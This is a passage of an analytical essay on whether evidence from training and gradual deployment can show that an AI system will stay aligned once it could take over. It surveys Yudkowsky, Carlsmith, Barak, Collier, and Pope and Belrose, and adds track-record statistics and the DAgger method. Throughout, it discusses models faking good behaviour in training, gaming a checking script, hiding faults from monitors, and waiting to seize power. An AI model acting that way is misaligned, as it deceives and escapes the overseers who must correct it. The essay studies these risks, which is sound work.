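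They use Newtonian mechanics to show how good a theory can look before it fails. It made accurate predictions in many fields, and one of the few signs of trouble was a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Anyone who used it to plan a delivery at close to the speed of light would have failed badly, but a regulator who refused permission because of Mercury's orbit would have looked ridiculous. They conclude that developers should stop pushing AI forward. The example shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens.

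### Good conduct without power

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls much the same difficulty the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters flatter him. Two of them are affectionate until they have the land, then treat him with contempt. Karnofsky asks how anyone can judge what AI systems will do with power over people when all the evidence comes from a time when people had power over the systems.

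Karnofsky contrasts this with car safety. A test crash shows fairly well what happens in a real one, and a driver will probably notice a faulty steering wheel on a quiet road. Faults that still get through usually lead to a few accidents and a recall. A closer parallel to Lear is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which engines switched on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, some of the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He supposes that regulators discovered this by testing cars on real roads and examining the device responsible. Nobody can safely run an equivalent road test on an AI system that might be able to take over, and examining the inside of one is still hard.

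The King Lear problem can arise even when the model isn't pretending. Karnofsky treats faked good behaviour as a separate problem, which he names after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who doped for years while appearing clean. A model could behave well while people are in charge, with no plan to behave badly later, and still do so in a position unlike any in its training, just as many people have taken a job with good intentions and later been corrupted by it.

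*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, first published by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in 2022, is about how training might leave a model with bad goals that nobody notices. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. In the mock accounts department, a model that aims to keep accurate books and a model that aims to satisfy the checking script will both match payments to invoices. The scores can't distinguish them until the two goals call for different actions, perhaps when the model gets the chance to edit the script. A distribution shift of this kind changes how the model acts on a bad goal it already had.

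Ngo and his co-authors add that a model may come to understand that it is in training. If it also has goals that its developers would want to remove, it has a reason to behave well for the time being, because bad behaviour would lead them to change it. High scores are then much weaker evidence about its goals, at least when the model can recognise a test. The paper describes how this could happen but does not estimate how often it would.

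People can take these worries seriously without thinking that today's models behave badly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's own staff, judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned". One would expect good behaviour at this early stage whether or not the King Lear problem is real, so today's good behaviour can't settle the matter.

### Why gradual progress may not close the gap

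The obvious response is to go slowly, as parents and licensing authorities do. Developers could build a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and learn from each one before building the next.

Holders of this view think that going slowly is better than going fast but doesn't solve the problem. However small the steps are, there is still a first system that could overpower humanity, and all the earlier evidence comes from systems that could not. Suppose Bob is promoted from running a town to running a county and then a province. At each level somebody above him can still remove him, so even a long and honest record only shows how he behaves when he could lose his job. A final promotion may involve only slightly more work than the one before, but after it nobody can remove him.

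The boundary may be less sharp than the words Before and After suggest. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so successive systems could each have a better chance than the last. A system with a one-in-ten chance might try anyway, perhaps because it expects a more capable rival to replace it, and if it failed, developers would have a strong warning. A more patient system would wait, so developers wouldn't get a warning from the systems they most needed it from. Others expect smaller failures to appear throughout and grow with each model, which is the main reason to think gradual deployment works.

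AI progress may not stay gradual. Yudkowsky expects fast gains in ability that could upset, at about the same time, many of the conditions that had kept a system safe. If he is right, developers would face several new problems with little time to study any of them.

### How an AI system could reach that position

The argument assumes that AI will at some point be able to take over. Carlsmith makes this assumption more precise by defining a decisive strategic advantage as a position from which one or more AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and he distinguishes four kinds.

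| Kind of advantage | What could disempower humanity | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | That agent tries |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents acting together | The whole group tries, and its members can coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents that seek power separately within a fairly short time | Enough of them do so before people can recover |
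| Long-term correlation | Many agents that seek power separately over a longer time | Enough of them do so, and people fail to correct the earlier cases |

Carlsmith thinks that people should try to prevent any single AI agent from ever getting a unilateral advantage, and that this may be possible. The rest of the world would have to stay strong enough to stop any one agent. Yudkowsky's critical try, at least in its usual form, would then never happen.

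Stopping one very capable AI agent may require others. A company might need one AI system to defend its network against an AI hacker, and another to check work that no employee can understand. Each added agent makes it harder for any one of them to take over alone, but together they may have enough power to succeed if they cooperate. People could try to keep the agents from communicating privately, though Carlsmith doubts this would work against systems far more capable than humans.

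Agents might not need to communicate. A war or a natural disaster could weaken human defences and give many separate systems the same opportunity in the same week. One system's open attempt could have a similar effect on the others. When attempts are months apart, people have a better chance of dealing with one before the next begins, so Carlsmith thinks the long-term kind is easier to avoid than the short-term kind.

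There could be several critical tries, or none, and people might not recognise one at the time. Rejecting the story of a single all-powerful machine is not enough to answer the argument, because the other kinds of advantage don't depend on that story.

### Whether lower stakes can teach enough

Even if a critical try does come, it won't necessarily go badly, and having to succeed the first time is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith observes that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try of a sort, since poison would leave the drinker no chance to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely.

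People sometimes succeed at very difficult things on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which engineers prepared for by working on similar enough problems that were much less dangerous. They couldn't rehearse the whole landing on the Moon, but they could learn enough elsewhere to be fairly confident.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore contains two claims that people often run together:

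1. There will be a first time when an AI system's failure is fatal to everyone.
2. People can't learn enough from safer situations to be confident before that time comes.

The conclusion that disaster is likely depends mostly on the second. A difference between training and real use is not enough to establish it, because conditions of use always differ from test conditions in some way. A machine built in America, for example, generally works in Australia. The difference has to affect the thing people are relying on, and power over the examiner is a good candidate for such a difference.

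In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and says that on its own it might not be very hard. He is confident, for instance, that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one. He worries about further difficulties that make AI unlike the friend. Developers may be unable to tell whether a model has done a complicated task honestly, so they can end up rewarding it for cheating. They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away. Some situations, such as tasks that take many months, are too slow or expensive to practise often. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well.

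He thinks the hardest obstacle would be a model that deliberately misleads its developers about how it will behave later. Engineers preparing for a Moon landing don't face this problem, because gravity and metal can't deceive them. If a model is deceptive, its good record in safe tests could be part of the deception, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. He thinks that if developers could rule this out, predicting the model's conduct under new conditions would become a much more ordinary scientific problem. The second claim therefore depends heavily on whether developers can rule out deception.

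Carlsmith also thinks an AI's aims can be less exact than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. They worry that a system with slightly wrong aims for the far future would pursue them so effectively that nothing people value would remain. He accepts this for a system left to run the future without correction. But developers mostly need a system that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as sabotage or copying itself out of the company's control. Such a system can be safe even if its aims for the far future are slightly wrong, just as a bookkeeper who won't steal can be trusted with the petty cash whatever her idea of a perfect society.

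Carlsmith acknowledges that a bigger target makes success on the first attempt more likely but doesn't provide a second attempt. He also shares their alarm at relying on the restraint of AI systems more capable than people. He points out that later systems bring new leaps, although a first success would be some evidence that the methods work, and the AI system that came through it could help with the next leap.

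Karnofsky takes a middle position. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* he describes reading a model's internal workings, limiting what it knows or can aim for, and using AI systems to check one another. Reading a model's workings would make evidence from safe conditions more informative, and limiting the model could delay the critical try. He has little sympathy with anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90. Lawfare's review of the book similarly calls the central thesis unproven, and lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

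Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that nobody can directly test the situation they fear most. Their argument that evidence from safer situations must be inadequate is weaker, because it depends on predictions about how future models will think and whether they will deceive. People who find those predictions uncertain still have a reason for caution, given how much harm a mistake would do.

### What no child is ever tested on

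No child is given power over everyone as part of growing up. Children who are given a hamster, a house key or a driving licence still live among people who can intervene, and so do adults. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey him, and Carlsmith notes that nobody alive could take over the world without other people's cooperation.

It is therefore hard to know how much of an adult's good conduct comes from values and how much from other people. The bookkeeper may be honest by temperament, or because of the auditor. The teenagers in Virginia drove more roughly once the supervising adult left the car, even though the police, other traffic and their own fear of injury were still there. One can assume little about how people would behave without even one of their restraints, let alone all of them.

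This considerably weakens the human example. Hardly anyone has held absolute power, so the fact that most children turn out tolerably well doesn't show that growing up gradually produces values that would survive it. Bob presumably had a childhood, in which he may have looked after a hamster, wasted his pocket money and passed his driving test, but it would still be reckless to make him dictator. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, giving AI something like a childhood would not by itself close the gap, since a real childhood doesn't close it for people.

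The human example is still partly relevant to smaller kinds of power. A parent alone with a baby could do it terrible harm, yet most parents look after it, often with nobody watching. Parents are under some restraint, since other people would probably discover serious harm later, but fear of being caught is a poor explanation for most of what they do for babies. Human values evidently can carry over to situations where one person has nearly complete power over another.

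Human societies are also reassuring in a different way, because they mostly avoid depending on any one person's fitness for absolute power. Carlsmith similarly aims to keep every AI agent weaker than the world around it. The comparison is less reassuring about groups. The soldiers of many countries could probably overthrow their governments if they all agreed to, and Carlsmith asks how much people's confidence that they won't depends on the soldiers' values and how much on other things. One of those things may be that soldiers come from different families and disagree about politics. But copies of one AI model have the same weights, so a fault in one is likely to be present in all.

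AI has one advantage over the human case, which is that researchers can put a model through far more situations than they could arrange for a person, at computer speed, and change it according to what they find. Carlsmith therefore thinks it may not be very hard to build an AI system of about human ability that people would trust more than a human to refuse a chance to take over the world. He adds that this isn't the standard that matters in the end, because people would need to be confident that the system would refuse, and few would have that confidence in Bob.

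## The view that deployment is already gradual

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks the story about Bob leaves out most of Bob's career. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI won't be safe by default and could one day cause a catastrophe, perhaps even extinction. But he doesn't believe everything will depend on one test. He wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that there would be no discrete "AGI moment", and he has made much the same objection to their book.

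### Bob's other jobs

Companies already use AI agents for short, well-defined tasks such as fixing a piece of code. Barak expects the tasks to grow from minutes to hours, then to days and months. An AI system would first do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager overseeing other AI systems. It might eventually run a real town, and later a province. Mistakes in any of these jobs do real damage, and the damage increases as the jobs get larger.

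If Bob were secretly selfish, he would have to seem perfectly helpful in every one of these posts. Barak finds that hard to believe of systems that aren't perfect at anything else. An agent that still loses its place in a long spreadsheet would have to hide its intentions without ever slipping. Barak thinks a bad tendency is much more likely to show up in failures that start small and grow, long before one could kill everybody.

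Bob also stands for several models, because each promotion may go to a newer model that is somewhat more capable than the last. Barak's critics say developers will have to learn from a few mild problems, such as a chatbot that users can talk into giving a drug recipe, and then face a completely different one, a system that could take over the world. Barak replies that developers won't have to make that jump. They will use the problems caused by earlier models to prepare for those the next one might cause, release it, see what goes wrong and repeat.

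Suppose three successive versions of a bookkeeping agent make unauthorised payments in 8, 5 and 3 jobs out of every thousand. The company has some reason to expect fewer from the fourth. If the figures are 3, 5 and 8, it has a reason to hold the fourth version back. Barak claims only that people will be able to see the trend, not that it will be good. He doubts that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after one more training run of a few hours, which is roughly what he thinks happens in the book's fictional takeover.

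How much time people get between steps is a separate question. Barak has pointed to measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take humans. He took this length to be quadrupling every year. That would leave a useful interval between AI matching a top hacker, a top team and the most capable states, and defenders would be using AI in the meantime. By 2026, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he thought the growth rate might be rising as AI begins to speed up AI development. If it is, the steps could stay the same size and still come too close together for anyone to learn much from each.

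Barak accepts another drawback of a gradual path. Some people hope to build an AI system that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and deploy powerful AI only afterwards. He expects no clear gap between these stages, so companies may be relying on AI for high-stakes work before the research is finished. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a more hopeful account of AI's help, in which each generation would only have to align a successor slightly more capable than itself and might understand that successor's workings better than people could. But this depends heavily on the first generation, since a fault it passed on could reach every later one.

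### Releasing systems that aren't perfect

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier argues that their case needs a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it at nearly everything. AI could do this by repeatedly improving itself. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will get more than one chance to get it right.

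Others in the debate argue that if AI can suddenly improve itself, a company might have an experimental model one week and an unstoppable one the next, with whatever flaws it had when the improvement began. Without sudden self-improvement, they argue, a company can release a flawed version, find the fault and fix it in the next one. Their usual example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023 and became jealous when it failed. Collier notes that such open hostility had become extremely rare by the time ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

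Sydney was an easy case, since it misbehaved in front of a reporter and nobody was in danger. The case shows that developers can correct an embarrassing fault between releases, but it is much weaker evidence that they can deal with a fault that a model hides, or one that does irreversible damage the first time it appears.

One defender of gradualism compares AI to genetically engineered people who become a little smarter and healthier with each generation. They gradually get more of the senior jobs and more of the wealth, though nobody builds "the superhuman" on any particular day. The comparison illustrates well how a transition could happen without a single decisive release, but by the end of it ordinary people are no longer in charge. Whether that is a good outcome depends on what the engineered people are like, and alignment research was supposed to answer the same question about AI.

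*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a MIRI researcher's rebuttal defending the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the book's case doesn't need a fast takeoff. In the book's own story, the AI system doesn't improve itself much until it has already won. The rebuttal compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Earlier space flights would be very relevant, but people would still get only one attempt. Experience with weaker AI is likewise practice at an easier, related task. Continuous progress can also be fast, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where a fairly smooth trend leads to a point where AI kills everyone.

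Collier replied that she had put the point too strongly, and that the book needs some radical discontinuity but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. She doesn't think there is a particular IQ at which a system can take over the world. For example, a plan that relies on an engineered virus might need many slow laboratory experiments however clever the planner is, and the biologists she asked were very sceptical that AI could skip them. AI might therefore be better than human experts at many things for a long time without being able to take over alone, and much would depend on what people did during that time. She also asked why studying current models should be no help in containing the fictional system if it only does more intensely what they already do.

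Collier claims only that gradual progress gives people a fair chance of being fine, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die. Her argument works well against their certainty. If she is right, people still get only one attempt at the asteroid, but they have better reasons to expect it to succeed.

More attempts also mean more chances to fail. Aligning this year's system doesn't guarantee success with next year's more capable one, and a fatal failure couldn't be undone. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the chance over ten generations would be nearly 10 per cent. To keep the total risk low, the risk from each generation would have to keep falling even as the systems became more powerful. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak judges that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the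 higher stakes.

### Gradual deployment as company policy

OpenAI calls its version of this view iterative deployment. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when toy systems would give way to world-changing ones, which is why it held back its early language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also wants to give people the benefits of AI and give society time to adapt.

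Only the first of these reasons describes a correction loop. The last is a reason to release a model even if nobody learns from the release. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to like a theory in which selling AI contributes to safety. The theory may still be right, but it needs support from cases where a limited release revealed a problem that testing had missed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence made it good at hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. The staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence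 of actions, and let users see and control more of the model's work. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This is a complete correction loop at fairly low stakes, and OpenAI took it as support for iterative deployment, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Yudkowsky could cite the same case, because the model failed in ways its earlier record gave no sign of. The account is also OpenAI's own and can include only failures that somebody noticed.

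In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. For now, it asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. This is similar to how parents decide when to give a child a house key. In both cases, someone has to judge when the learner has earned the next step, and the obvious evidence to ask for is a clean record.

### What a clean record proves

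Suppose a company gives its bookkeeping agent 1,000 test jobs and the agent makes no serious mistakes. If the agent's chance of a serious mistake on each job is p, regardless of how the other jobs went, then its chance of making none in n jobs is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The company wants to know how large p could be without making its clean record surprising. A common standard is to find the p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

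(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 jobs without a serious mistake, the bound is 0.3 per cent, so the record is still compatible with up to about 3,000 serious mistakes in a million uses.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
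|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but we can't tell from the record alone. Three thousand misspelt supplier names in a million jobs would be a nuisance, while 3,000 payments to fraudsters could ruin many companies. A record long enough to justify one kind of permission may therefore be much too short for another.

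Parents rely on shorter track records. A child who has fed a hamster for 100 days without a lapse could, by the same arithmetic, still forget on about 11 days a year. Parents don't do this calculation before handing over a house key, because they have talked to the child for years and know roughly how children work. Developers also have evidence besides the track record, but they have far less experience of what a new model is like.

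One of the best arguments for the gradual view is that limited deployment can provide enough runs, all from real work, to find rare faults. Some faults are very rare, like those Anthropic caught when it monitored Opus 5. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, about nine out of ten tests of 1,000 runs will miss it.

Gradual deployment helps only if someone notices the failures. If monitoring detects only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, and 1,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with up to about 6,000 serious mistakes per million. The runs also have to be independent. A thousand attempts at nearly identical invoices provide much less evidence than a thousand different jobs.

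Most importantly, the bound assumes that later jobs resemble the earlier ones. An agent might be honest with every payment under a thousand pounds and dishonest with the first one over a million. If the test contained no payments over a million, its 1,000 clean runs don't show how the agent would handle them, and 100,000 more of the same kind wouldn't either. Someone has to give the agent large payments to make, or find out another way.

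A comment titled *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?* calls one stage of this problem the "alignment uncanny valley". At this stage, models fail rarely enough that people are tempted to trust them with sensitive work, but nobody can bring the failure rate as close to zero as that work requires. People are more tempted when a model has gone a long time without failing.

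### A model that waits

Deployment will eventually expose a model that fails at random, but it may not expose a deceptive one, which could behave well until it was able to take over.

One of Barak's critics shows how this could happen even if ability grows smoothly. In the critic's example, an AI system's chance of taking over the world rises by one percentage point a day, and the system will try once it thinks its chance is 23 per cent. For 22 days nothing happens. A careful company might trick the system into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it tries on day 18 instead of day 23. The company would learn something valuable, but the takeover would have an 18 per cent chance of succeeding.

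Barak answers that the example assumes a system that wants nothing except to take over. A system with more ordinary bad aims would have reasons to act earlier. If it already ran a decent-sized company, it could divert the company's money to its own purposes. It would pass up that chance and wait for a successor several generations later only if it treated the successor's victory as its own. Several companies will also be making models, with many copies of each, and he expects some of the copies to give themselves away.

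His point about motives seems stronger than his point about numbers. If one copy of a model has good reason to wait, the others probably do too, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent chances of a slip.

Another critic agrees with Barak that researchers can study deceptive models in advance but thinks the work could easily go wrong. Suppose every model above a certain ability can reliably hide its deception, and takeover becomes possible at some higher ability. Researchers can then study deception only in models below the first level. Near that level they will catch some deceptive models and miss others, and when a model seems to stop deceiving them after training, they won't know whether it became honest or slightly better at hiding. Barak accepts that this is among the hardest things to study. He still expects useful results from current models, even if one is that the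 problem gets worse with scale.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

The gradual view also depends on developers responding well to the failures they see. They may instead explain a failure away or fix only its visible symptoms.

Suppose an agent pays some invoices twice, and a checking script starts to catch it. The developers train against whatever the script catches, and the number of double payments it detects falls to zero. The agent may have learned not to pay twice, or it may have learned to split the second payment into two smaller ones that the script doesn't recognise. The count would be zero in both cases. One researcher who worked with Barak on a study of covert behaviour in models expects that observed misbehaviour will normally fall in this way, and that the fall will look like progress. He also thinks people will put up with more misbehaviour from a model as it becomes more useful.

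Barak thinks developers will need new methods, and that if they miss a fault in the laboratory, they will see its effects in the world while the harm is still limited. OpenAI's suspension of its long-task model is some evidence that developers do act on such warnings, though OpenAI had comparatively little to lose in that case because the model had few users and no customers yet.

The means of correction can fail as well. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay by Yudkowsky, gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander whose engineers could correct some mistakes after launch by sending new software. But if the equipment that received the corrections failed, nobody could reach it to fix it. A company that plans to repair its AI system after release similarly depends on the system and on the company's own monitoring to let the repair through. A reader's reply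 objects that the essay offers historical analogies and few firm claims, and that showing a problem could be extremely hard falls well short of establishing the more extreme position. The objection seems fair. The Viking example gives developers a reason to check that their means of correction would survive the faults they are meant to correct, but it doesn't show how often those means would fail.

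Barak admits that people could have many chances and waste all of them. He expects the harm to grow roughly exponentially if developers are on a path to disaster, so there would be plenty of warning signs. In the Oregon study, the parents of the most troubled boys also had plenty of warning signs, and they responded by supervising less.

Later warnings could be harder to act on than early ones. One critic of the gradual view points out that much of the stock market's value now depends on investment in AI, which wasn't true five years earlier, and expects the pressure against stopping to keep growing. If hospitals, banks and power companies also come to rely on these systems, withdrawing a faulty one will itself do harm. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers can't withdraw its AI agent as easily as a parent can take back a house key for a week, even if the warning signs are clear.

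## The view that training corrects more than childhood does

By the time a company depends on its bookkeeping agent, the model has been corrected far more often than a child is while growing up. AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose consider this a major reason for optimism. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct at about 1 per cent.

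Pope and Belrose base part of their case on a comparison with raising children. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes it at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* before disagreeing with much of it. Parents can set an example, praise and punish, but they can only act on a child's brain from outside, and some children do the opposite of what they are told to rebel. Pope and Belrose find it striking that such crude methods work so well, since most people pick up the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. They argue that developers have much better tools, so they ought to get better results.

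### What developers can do that parents can't

Suppose the agent in the mock accounts department pays a supplier whose bank details changed suspiciously the day before. The developer can restore the agent and the mock bank to their state that morning and run the same day a thousand times. She can change one sentence in the supplier's email and see whether the agent still pays. The agent has no memory of the earlier runs, so they can't have made it wary. She can also put two snapshots of the agent through an identical day and keep the better one, or delete both and go back to last month's. A parent can't rerun an afternoon to find out whether a child owned up only because grandmother was in the room.

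Defenders of this view add that developers can justify spending more on correction than parents can. Nobody would spend $50 million on making one child more honest, but a developer might spend that on a model, because every copy of it would then be more honest.

The developer can also change the model directly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve the score, then moves all the weights slightly in the better direction. Pope and Belrose call AI a "white box" for this reason. Nate Soares took the phrase to mean that people understand what goes on inside a model, and objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having the weights is very far from understanding them. Pope replied in the comments that he and Belrose meant only that people can optimise the weights, which they can do without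 knowing how the model works.

Both can be right. Byrnes says it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model wrote "apple" rather than "banana". A developer could still train it to write "banana" in a few minutes.

Pope and Belrose also argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the network that held the plan could be used to improve the score instead. Byrnes answers that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, though he guesses that this is because brains edit desires by a cruder method. The argument seems to depend on how much the plan lowers the score. Gradient descent puts little pressure on a plan that takes up little of the network and never changes an answer during training, but much more on one that occasionally leads to a bad answer.

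Rerunning the same day works because the weights stay fixed while the agent is being tested. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to keep learning as it works, as people do. Reading the news would then change the model slightly, so earlier tests would have been run on a model that no longer existed. Defenders reply that developers can include this learning in the tests by letting copies learn in different surroundings and checking the results. This is easier for a month of learning than for ten years. A model that learned from its mistakes at work would be more like a child, but harder to test in advance.

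### Evolution and upbringing as precedents

Yudkowsky's main example of good conduct breaking down is human evolution, which produced people who invented contraception. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this example has almost no bearing on AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities increase suddenly and the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

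Pope argues that developers can correct a model as it learns, which evolution could not do with a brain. Natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes once a generation. Between those changes, each brain learns by itself. If it makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and natural selection intervenes in none of them. It could not, for example, stop a young man from deciding to take a vow of celibacy. Developers adjust the model itself at every step of training. Pope thinks none of them would be foolish enough to copy evolution's arrangement, in which the learner does billions of times more learning than its supervisor and runs without any checks.

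He also denies that people were trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. Each person learns continuously from birth, so someone who grows up in a city is a new learner in new surroundings. Contraception is therefore not a case of a finished system meeting conditions it wasn't trained for.

This does weaken Yudkowsky's precedent, but it also weakens the case for finding childhood reassuring. If people are in training all their lives, they never go through the step from training to deployment that a model with fixed weights does, so their good behaviour isn't evidence that the step goes well. Pope thinks we can learn more about AI from human learning than from evolution, but he calls that a "stupidly low bar".

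Some critics dispute his history. Animals pass on what they have learned or made in many ways, such as teaching their young or leaving them a beaver dam, so he may be wrong that human culture suddenly released learning that had been going to waste. The human leap may therefore have been less abrupt than he describes, but the point about supervision still holds.

People also disagree about what all this correction teaches a model. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that gradient descent is vastly better than evolution at instilling complex concepts, and notes that Claude 4.5 Opus can define genetic fitness very well. Soares would accept this, since he never doubted that AI would understand what people want, only that it would care. Pope says he and Belrose meant that human values are easy for a network to base decisions on as well as to learn, so a model should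 be aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation. A model's ability to define a concept is little evidence of whether training will produce alignment before that level of capability.

Pope also expects the methods of correction to keep working as models improve. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the advances would interfere disastrously with any of the methods, although some combinations would need ordinary engineering to work together. He was more concerned about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because small changes could compound. He made these predictions in April 2023 and urged researchers to measure the interference.

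Byrnes has a more basic objection to the comparison with parents. He thinks children mostly turn out kind because evolution gave them drives that make them want to fit in and to imitate people they admire. To him, crediting parents with this sounds almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. He has since named one such drive Approval Reward, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He allows that today's language models have something like it, but future systems might not. If he is right, the number of corrections is a poor measure of an upbringing, because a child who already wants her parents' approval might need only a few hundred, while a million might not be enough for a learner that doesn't.

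### Why a learner needs correction of its own mistakes

A mathematical result helps show which corrections matter most. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a learner that copies an expert at a task with T steps. In situations the expert encounters, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. The loss at each step is at most 1.

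A mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and may get every remaining step wrong. The first mistake could happen at any of T steps, with probability ε at each, and could spoil up to T steps. On average, the learner therefore gets at most T²ε more steps wrong than the expert.

Ross and colleagues reduce this with a method called dataset aggregation, or DAgger:

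1. The expert does the task, and a program trains the learner to copy the expert's actions.
2. The learner does the task. For every situation it gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes, the expert records the right action.
3. The program adds these records to all the earlier ones, trains the learner again on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

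Suppose an agent reconciles an account in 100 steps, with ε = 0.001 and u = 1:

Copying only: T²ε = 100² × 0.001 = 10

Correction of its own mistakes: uTε = 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1

The first figure is an upper limit. Even an agent that got every step wrong after its first mistake would average only about 4.9 wrong steps, because about nine in ten of its runs would be perfect and about half the steps would be wrong in the tenth. The second figure is the result we would expect if mistakes never led to further mistakes.

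The hundredfold difference depends on several assumptions. The two error rates are measured in different situations, and 0.001 is harder to achieve in the second case because the learner has to be that accurate in situations caused by its own mistakes. The figure of 0.1 also leaves out a term that shrinks with more rounds, and the method needs an expert who can say what to do in every one of those situations.

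The assumption that u is 1 matters most for the comparison with childhood, because it means that mistakes are easy to put right. That is true of a wrong ledger entry but often not of a payment to a fraudster. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the corrected learner then has no better guarantee than the copier, so this sort of correction works best when someone can undo the harm.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A learner that only copied a human driver kept falling off, and more laps from the driver didn't help, because they were all much alike and included no recoveries. A learner trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner that only copied it would get stuck right up against obstacles, where it had never seen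 the expert jump. Learners that practised from their own mistakes eventually got free. The benefit was much smaller in a test of reading handwritten words, where accuracy per letter rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent, since misreading one letter has little effect on reading the next.

Children get this kind of correction all the time, because parents respond to what their child has just done. Pretraining is closer to copying, since the model learns from text by people who were seldom recovering from the mistakes it makes. Reinforcement learning partly makes up for this, because the model learns from its own attempts. But the correction is usually less informative than in DAgger, because a score doesn't show what the model should have done.

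Training also covers only what its environment contains. If the mock bank never locks an account after three wrong passwords, the agent gets no practice dealing with a locked account. Resetting the environment can also create a gap. If an attempt ends as soon as the agent pays an invoice twice, the agent may learn to avoid double payments, but it won't learn to report one or get the money back.

### How developers choose tasks of the right difficulty

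Developers can at least choose the tasks well, which is called curriculum learning. Some of this work explicitly draws on Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. For example, *ZPD Teaching Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2019) is about which of several teacher programs a learning agent should follow at a given moment.

Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn the idea into a rule for picking tasks. If p is the learner's present chance of succeeding at a task, and p* is the best possible learner's chance, the rule favours tasks for which p(p* − p) is largest. This product is small when p is small, because the task is too hard for the learner, and when p* − p is small, because there is little left to learn. For tasks that the best possible learner would always pass, p* is 1 and the best choice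 is a task the learner passes half the time. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a follow-up, also steers the choice towards the tasks the developer ultimately cares about.

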